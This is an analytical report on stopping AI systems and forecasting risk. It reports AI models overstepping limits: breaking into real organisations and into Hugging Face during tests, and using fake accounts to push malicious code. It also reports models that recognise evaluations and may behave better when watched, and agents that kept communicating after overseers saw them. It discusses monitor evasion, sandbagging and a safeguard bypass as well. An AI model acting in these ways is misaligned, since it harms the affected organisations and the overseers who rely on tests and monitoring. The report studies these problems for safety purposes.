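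According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had used the bypass to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used one of the other models.

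Sacks said the same bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but other people could test the models it named in its claim. The government also had other concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials were already unhappy about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos.

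The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easy the technique would be to find. Agreeing on a scale in advance would leave less to argue about in an emergency, though people could still disagree about the scores.

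The legal authority for the order was also unclear. Rozenshtein considers the order plausible under export law but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The Commerce Department could impose its requirement immediately by letter, without public consultation. But a rule about foreigners was a clumsy way to address a weakness anyone could exploit, and in practice it cut off Americans too.

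Some observers saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Whether or not they were right, a company that suspects a political motive may be slower to comply with the next request, even if the danger is real.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. These mistaken blocks are a smaller version of the false-alarm problem, and they continue after the emergency is over.

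The episode shows that a government can halt a model within hours if the company controls access to it and obeys the law. The conditions were favourable, because officials were worried about people misusing the model rather than the model acting on its own, and no copies had spread to computers outside the companies' control.

### What customers did instead

The withdrawal was also less disruptive than it would have been a year later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few of them can have come to rely on it after only three days. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Even so, Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests to Fable 5 through Netlify, a web-hosting company, were failing the next morning.

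The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single tool or model. Customers who follow this advice protect themselves and also make a dangerous system easier to stop, because having a substitute ready lowers *C*.

Many developers use AI models through OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of them. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used OpenRouter's traffic data to track which models they chose. Anthropic's models handled 19.1% of the text sent through OpenRouter before Fable 5's release, 20.7% in the week of the release and 17.6% two weeks later, so much of the fall reversed a brief rise. Over the same two weeks, the share of GLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company z.ai, rose from a reported 0% to 6.7%. The zero appears to be a mistake, since the post's own daily figures imply that an older GLM model had nearly 2% of the traffic in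 early June.

The post attributes most of Anthropic's loss to GLM. But z.ai released a new version, GLM-5.2, within days of the withdrawal at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and some customers would probably have tried it even without the withdrawal. OpenRouter's users may also not be typical, because they can change models very easily. The data suggest that some developers moved part of their work elsewhere and that most of Anthropic's customers on the service stayed.

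The kind of model they moved to may matter more than the number who moved. Gordon (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that neither the developer nor a government can cut off an open model that people run on their own computers. Consultants told him that governments would consider such models, and building their own, more seriously. Using a kill switch on one company's model could therefore leave more people relying on models that have no kill switch. The June figures are too mixed to show that this happened on a large scale, but officials would have to consider the risk each time they thought about using a kill switch.

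### The protests over GPT-4o

People can also become so attached to a particular model that a substitute does not satisfy them. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

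Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He said that suddenly withdrawing models people used in their work was a mistake. VentureBeat reported that he promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

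*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6–14 August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. One user said losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. About 27% of posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and some users called it a friend or a safe haven.

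Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The study can show only that the loss of choice and the protest appeared together in the posts, not that one caused the other. If Lai is right, an emergency shutdown would be especially likely to provoke protest, because it has to be sudden and compulsory.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found similar comments in Japanese, including one from a user who had cried all morning, so the reaction was not confined to English speakers. Neither study shows how common the reaction was. Even so, OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had restored GPT-4o after feedback from "a subset" of its paying users, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth.

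GPT-4o had known safety problems, though nobody urgently needed to stop it. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model flatter people too much, and it later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Some of what users wanted back was close to what the company was trying to reduce. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself.

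People may keep an AI system running even if it does nothing to avoid shutdown. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o planned to win its users' loyalty or asked them to defend it. But developers train models partly on what people like, and if they also keep the models that people protest about losing, the models that remain in use will tend to be the ones people grow attached to. The effect resembles self-preservation, but it doesn't require the models to have goals of their own.

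Before OpenAI tried a second time to retire GPT-4o, it reduced demand for the model by adding warmer conversational styles to its newer models, and waited until only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this share could still be about 100,000 people. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said that thousands of messages about the model were coming in. Some users tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside programs use its models.

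Despite the protests, OpenAI removed GPT-4o again 190 days after first removing it. Wu's analysis of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 suggests that many protesters never accepted the newer models as adequate replacements. The company overcame the protests mainly by waiting until most people had moved on. It could wait because it was willing to keep GPT-4o running in the meantime, which would not be an option with a system that was doing serious harm.

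## Why the behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict

The rule for deciding whether to stop a system depends on *p*, the probability that the system will do serious harm if it keeps running. For a new AI model, people have to estimate *p* from tests, theory and the behaviour of earlier models.

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that nobody can predict exactly what a system will do next, that nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do, or that nobody can rule out harmful behaviour. Each claim needs different evidence. Not knowing a system's exact actions in advance is usually harmless, since people ask these systems for answers they don't already have. Not being able to rule out serious harm is a much bigger problem, and unexpected abilities matter mostly because they can make such harm harder to rule out.

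### Predicting the result but not the moves

A weak chess player who meets a grandmaster can confidently predict the result but not the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could predict every move could play just as well. People often credit this point to Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what minds cleverer than ours would do.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that finding out an AI system's goals already requires predicting what it will do. They are replying to the argument that people don't need to predict the actions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, if they know its goals. The agent trained to collect a coin, for example, seemed to have the right goal until researchers moved the coin.

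The rules of chess limit how a player can win. Outside a game, the way an AI system pursues a goal can cause harm even if everyone knows what the goal is. Anyone could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would try to pass their hacking tests in July 2026, but one of the ways they tried was by breaking into Hugging Face.

### Why no program can check every other program

If people cannot foresee harmful behaviour themselves, they might hope to write a program that checks for it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argue that no program can do this for every possible AI system. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell which will happen. The argument goes like this:

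1. Suppose someone has written a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and its input, and always answers correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Pick any program *P* and any input *x*.
3. Write a new program *Q* that simulates *P* running on *x*, sealed off from the outside world. If the simulation finishes, *Q* then does something harmful. Otherwise, *Q* does nothing else.
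4. *Q* harms people if *P* halts on *x*, and only then.
5. Give *Q* to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether *P* halts on *x*.
6. This works for every *P* and *x*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning rules out a general test for whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators. Engineers don't need a test that works on every program, because they can write programs that are easy to check and reject any they cannot check.

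The theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all. This is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Engineers can prove that a specific program has a specific property. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For example, the proofs show that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to be very slow; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

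"Harm to people" has no exact definition, unlike a memory error. Whether an email does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which no proof about the program alone can establish. Proofs are therefore more promising for the software around an AI model, such as the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, than for the model's own behaviour.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader argument, meant to apply to a single intelligent system, whatever program it runs. They argue that an intelligent system cannot know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. A method for predicting whether its decisions will be safe would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run the method too. The system would then know the result of its own thinking in advance. They take this to be impossible and conclude that no such method exists.

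A prediction of an AI system's behaviour can be useful without being certain. A vegetarian can be quite sure of not ordering the steak without going through the reasons again. Engineers would be happy with a reliable estimate that the chance of serious harm is below one in a billion, but such an estimate is hard to get.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of its safety tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

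A failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000 can still mean up to 300,000 failures if a model is used a billion times.

| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. Passing 10,000 tests doesn't show whether a model is perfect or fails once in a million uses, because a model with that failure rate would still pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time. Over a billion uses, it would fail about 1,000 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, since a thousand break-ins would matter far more than a thousand rude replies.

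The bound also holds only if the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 situations, each repeated 100 times with different names and dates, the testers may learn little more than they would from 100 tests. The bound could then be close to 3%.

Testers can predict rare failures better by looking at near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request in a set was to make a model do something harmful, even when it had not done so. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they could extend the pattern from a small set to a larger one. Engineers forecast rare floods from ordinary high water in a similar way. The researchers' forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

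This method is a big improvement on counting failures. Starting from 10,000 tests, it would cover about 10 million uses, still only a hundredth of a billion. It also works only if later requests resemble the ones in the test, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

### When use differs from testing

Suppose 1% of a model's uses involve a situation that its testers never thought of, and the model fails in one of every 100 such cases. It will then fail 100,000 times in a billion uses. Running more tests of the same kind will never reveal these failures.

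Anthropic's searches for break-ins by its own models show how much a failure rate depends on which situations people count. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million records of many kinds, including ordinary training and tests unrelated to hacking, and found four incidents, or about one in 120 million.

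Both figures describe much the same events. Someone who checked 10,000 of the 481 million records at random would have had roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of seeing any of the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 act outside the scope of its test in nine of 43 runs (21%). The institute was counting a somewhat different kind of behaviour, in a powerful model with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. But a rate of four in 481 million, or one in 120 million, would have been a very poor guide to what happened in that test.

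### Models that recognise tests

Testing can also differ from use because a model recognises when someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, only 1,000 results are useful, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises 99.9%, only ten are useful, and the bound is about 26%.

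In 2025, models could already distinguish tests from real use fairly well. Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

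There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that a model misbehaved less when its reasoning mentioned being in a test, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising their tests. The same doubt applies to experiments on whether models accept shutdown.

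A similar disagreement followed the UK institute's test of Mythos 5. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were in a test. Better training should also improve how the models behave in real work, but if they recognised the test, we can infer very little from it about their behaviour there.

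A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, Claude attacked real organisations after being told it was in a simulation. Making a model suspicious of its surroundings is not a safe solution either, because a model that learns to expect tests may become more careless in the real world.

### Predicting what the next model can do

The next model may have abilities that nobody has tested. For several years, researchers argued about whether such abilities appear without warning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the tests.

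Gradual improvement in a model can look like the sudden appearance of an ability if only complete answers are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *d*. If it earns credit only for a completely correct answer, its expected score is *d*<sup>5</sup>. As *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Counting correct digits instead would show the gradual progress.

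Schaeffer and colleagues were right that the underlying progress can be gradual, but success at dangerous tasks can still rise sharply, because many of them fail if any step fails. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and an agent completes each with probability 0.8, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. With a probability of 0.95 per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time, and with 0.99, about 82%. Testers who measure the separate steps may be able to predict this rise if they know what the steps are.

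By 2025 the argument had shifted to how well trends predict particular skills. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict larger models' scores on specific tasks from smaller models' scores. They found predictable trends in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Broad measures have been easier to predict. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human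 times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, that is about eight months of progress.

Even a 10% error in the doubling time compounds when people forecast years ahead. If horizons double every seven months, they grow 35-fold in three years. If the true doubling time is 10% longer or shorter, they grow 26-fold or 52-fold. A forecast with that range may be good enough for a government deciding how urgently to prepare, but it doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do.

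AI progress can match forecasts overall while a particular ability develops sooner than expected. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release and judged it roughly on trend overall. But Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. A forecaster who was right about overall progress could therefore have overestimated by about seven months how long people who defend computer systems had to prepare.

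Testers may also be unable to measure what a new model can do once they have it. Mythos 5 attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved. METR would have needed more hard tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

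### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

A developer has to combine all this evidence into a judgement about whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts. It argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. If a model had hidden misalignment that affected all its behaviour, the report rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

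Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It raised the rating because of that year's hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One of the four incidents dated from January, so Anthropic made the February rating without knowing everything that had already happened. The higher rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more dangerous in those months.

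In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

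The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. With these limits, the review could easily have missed a problem but is less likely to have exaggerated one.

A judgement that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited has to be made again for each stronger model. It also requires measuring those capabilities, and in June METR had not found the limits of Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought these models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.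 Anthropic had concluded that they had not, though with less confidence than before.

METR has relied on a model's track record in other reviews. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour they had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. Public use is a sensible source of evidence about a released model, but that evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release one.

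### A score for loss of control

Some researchers hope to predict loss of control before it happens by measuring the conditions that would make it possible. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct needs a motive, an ability and weak control. They score each AI model on misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and evasion of monitoring (*E*), using 29 sets of tests, and multiply the results:

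loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*.

They multiply the three scores because they think all three have to be present. A model that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.125 overall, and a model that scores zero on any of them gets zero.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by running 13 models through 400 simulated cases, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could kill another program to free some up. In another, an agent could trick a more privileged agent into sharing its access. A model failed a case only if it completed the harmful act and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

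Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual pairs of a model and a scenario, it was 0.57, which means the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score was therefore much better at predicting which models were risky than which scenarios would cause trouble. Even the 0.84 is a rough estimate, because there were only 13 models and five of them belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95.

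The separate scores are perhaps more useful than the total. Models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes noticing monitoring, but only 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Most of them could tell they were being watched, but far fewer acted on it. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering raised their scores for misaligned motives by 18–33%. More capable models were not always riskier. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it did more to evade monitoring.

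The scores also helped reduce failures. The researchers trained one Qwen model only on the motives where it had scored badly, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training it on all five motives worked equally well but damaged its general abilities more. Telling the monitor which tricks to expect had a smaller effect on its own, but combining this with the targeted training lowered the failure rate to 22%, which is still far from safe.

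It is less clear that the framework predicts loss of control. The prompts in several of the published examples push the model towards the harmful act. In one example, the prompt tells an agent to hide a copy of attack code before deleting the original, and the test counts it as a failure if the agent does so unnoticed. That may measure obedience to bad instructions more than the model's own goals. The predictor and the outcome are also quite similar, since each scenario combines the kinds of behaviour that the 29 sets of tests measure. A stronger monitor than GPT-4.1 would presumably have caught more of the failures.

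Nobody has yet compared the scores with real events. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to suggest a substantial danger, but there is no known score at which people would lose control. The scores are also not probabilities, and the Qwen model failed 32% of the cases but scored no higher than 0.17. A more convincing test would be to score new models, publish the predictions, and then compare them with how the models behave in ordinary use.

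The multiplication leaves out how people respond to a failure, which partly determines how long the failure lasts and can't be measured by testing the model alone. A model that is bad at evading monitors gets a low score, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents kept communicating for weeks after staff had seen their message board, so they did not need to be good at hiding.

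## Why human responses to rapid AI change are hard to forecast

Tests of an AI model cannot show whether staff will believe an alarm or whether managers will accept the lost revenue from a shutdown, so people have to forecast these responses separately.

Forecasters have no close past cases to compare AI with, and AI changes faster than researchers can study how people use it. People also often wait to see what others do before they act. Publishing a forecast can itself change the outcome, because people react to it.

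### Choosing a comparison

Forecasters usually predict how people will respond to something new by starting with how they responded to something similar. For AI, reasonable comparisons lead to opposite predictions. The slow spread of electric power suggests that people will take decades to adjust. But in early 2020, many governments closed schools and borders within weeks of learning about a new virus, which suggests that people could respond to AI quickly.

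Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of the dispute over whether AI will transform society is about history. The two sides disagree about how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Knowing more about how AI works would not settle either question. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal production in the 1900s to predict that, by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

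Experts who agree that AI will play a much larger role in people's lives can still disagree about how people will respond. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, canvassed 386 experts for Elon University. About 82% thought AI's role would be significantly larger within ten years. But 45% expected people to be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient by then, while about half expected them to be somewhat to very resilient. The experts also divided almost equally over whether people would be mostly satisfied with AI, mostly dissatisfied, or equally both. More than 4,000 people were invited and most did not reply, so these percentages don't represent experts in general.

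### Evidence that arrives too late

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of forecasting research for RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review cites a study of Danish workers that found AI had made little difference to the labour market up to early 2024. The cited version of the study came out in October 2025, about a year and a half after the period it describes. If the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in that time, so the study may be a poor guide to 2026 even if it is right about 2024.

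Asking people is quicker but not always reliable. In a randomised trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues also describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders them. It doesn't show whether current tools save time, because the ones it tested are now well out of date.

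Forecasts based on past behaviour also face a problem that more recent data would not remove, which economists call the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that people's behaviour under one set of rules may not continue under another, because they adjust to the new rules. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some thought governments could use inflation to create jobs. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Governments therefore could not rely on the old pattern, though it was real, to predict what would happen if they tried to exploit it.

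The same problem would affect new rules for AI. Suppose a company voluntarily discloses ten safety incidents a year, and the government then introduces a fine for each one. If disclosures fall to four, officials can't tell whether the company has become safer or has stopped looking for incidents. Anthropic found its models' 2026 break-ins by searching its own records. A company that expected a fine for whatever it found would have less reason to search.

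Lucas's critique allows that people may behave the same way under a new rule, or change their behaviour predictably. A forecaster who understands what people want and what limits them can often work out how they would respond. AI makes this harder because it may also change what people want. Few forecasters in 2022 would have expected users to protest at the retirement of a chatbot, as GPT-4o's users did in 2025.

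### When people wait for each other

Even a forecaster who knows exactly what each person wants may be unable to predict what a group will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of a riot, and the same reasoning applies to AI companies deciding whether to pause.

Suppose each of 100 companies is willing to pause once enough others have. The first will pause whatever the others do, the second will pause after one other has, the third after two others have, and so on up to 99. When the first company pauses, the second does too, then the third, until all 100 have paused.

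Now suppose the company that was willing to follow one other waits for two instead. The first company pauses and nobody follows, so one company pauses instead of 100. The average number of others that a company waits for rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, and no realistic survey would detect the difference.

Granovetter designed his example so that one small change alters the outcome. If 20 companies were willing to pause unconditionally, one company's change of mind would matter much less. Companies can also talk to each other and announce the conditions on which they would pause, though competition law may limit what they can agree. But only a few companies make the most capable models, so the others' decisions are unlikely to offset one company's. Voters and politicians also react to each other, since politicians read polls and many voters take their views from the politicians they support.

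### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an AI disaster could affect the outcome it predicts. It might lead governments and companies to take precautions that make the disaster less likely, or persuade them that AI is so powerful that they must build it before their rivals do.

A simple model includes both possibilities. Suppose the chance of serious harm is

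0.5 × (1 − *s* × *p*),

where *p* is the published forecast, and *s* measures how strongly people respond to it with precautions. If nobody responds, *s* is 0 and the chance is 0.5. A positive *s* means that the warning makes people more careful, and a negative *s* means that it speeds up a race.

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. To find it, set the chance of harm equal to *p*:

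*p* = 0.5 × (1 − *s* × *p*), which gives *p* = 1 / (2 + *s*).

| How people respond | *s* | Chance of harm if the forecaster publishes 0.5 | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore the forecast | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They take precautions | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| They speed up a race | −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The correct forecast therefore ranges from one third to two thirds, even though the technology is the same in every row. More research on the AI system would not narrow that range, because the forecast varies only with *s*, which nobody has measured. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of many similar dangers that had different published forecasts. No such cases exist for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

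In this model, an accurate forecast may not be the most useful one. When *s* is 1, announcing that harm is certain reduces its chance to zero, while publishing the self-consistent forecast leaves it at a third. A forecaster who cares about safety therefore has a reason to exaggerate. If people notice the exaggeration, they will take later warnings less seriously and *s* will fall, which is the Lucas critique again, applied to forecasters. If *s* is actually −0.5, announcing that harm is certain raises its chance to 0.75.

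There are examples of responses in both directions. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target for the whole industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in AI's power to transform society creates similar pressure to get there first. On the other hand, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded with proposals for governing AI less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published a statement in May 2023 warning of extinction. These were proposals rather than actual precautions, though, and it would be hard to argue from them that *s* is positive.

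A single warning can both prompt precautions, by frightening regulators, and speed up the race, by attracting investors. If precautions add 1.0 to the net effect *s* and the race subtracts 0.9, *s* is 0.1, and a 20% error in either estimate could change its sign.

### Social scientists and the pandemic year

Researchers have tested how well experts forecast social change, though not change caused by AI. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments held during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of scientists predicted 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, polarisation, and bias about race and gender. They received more than three years of past data for each measure and could use any method.

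| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures on which scientists significantly beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The simple methods needed no knowledge of society. One used the historical average, another took random steps like those in past data, and the third extended a straight line. The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public. The scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on four measures and no better on the other eight.

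To compare measures with different units, the organisers used a score called the mean absolute scaled error:

score = average size of the forecast errors ÷ average month-to-month change in the earlier data.

A score of 1 means the forecasts missed by about as much as the measure normally moved in a month. In the first tournament, average scores ranged from about 1 for the easiest measure to nearly 6 for the hardest. The political measures were among the hardest, although their data came from reputable national polls.

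In the first tournament, forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the last six (scores of 3.16 and 2.59, where higher is worse), although forecasts usually get worse further into the future. Many of the measures had moved abruptly when the pandemic began and then drifted back towards normal. The teams had mostly started from the latest figures, and for several measures they expected too little change. Their forecasts were least accurate when society was changing fastest, which is also when a forecast of people's response to AI would matter most.

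Forecasts were more accurate when teams had more recent data. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the later forecasts had about a fifth less error than the earlier ones for the same six months. Teams with members who had published research on the topic did slightly better, and simpler statistical models did better than complicated ones. The experts' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

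The tournaments are only indirect evidence about AI. They covered attitudes and moods rather than decisions such as whether to shut something down, and about half the teams used no data model. The results are a good reason to distrust a confident expert who has no data, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can forecast social change, since some teams did consistently better than others.

### Forecasts about AI

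In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in their fields and others "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

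More recent forecasts have also fallen behind quickly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed experts on how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 3.4 hours, and that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

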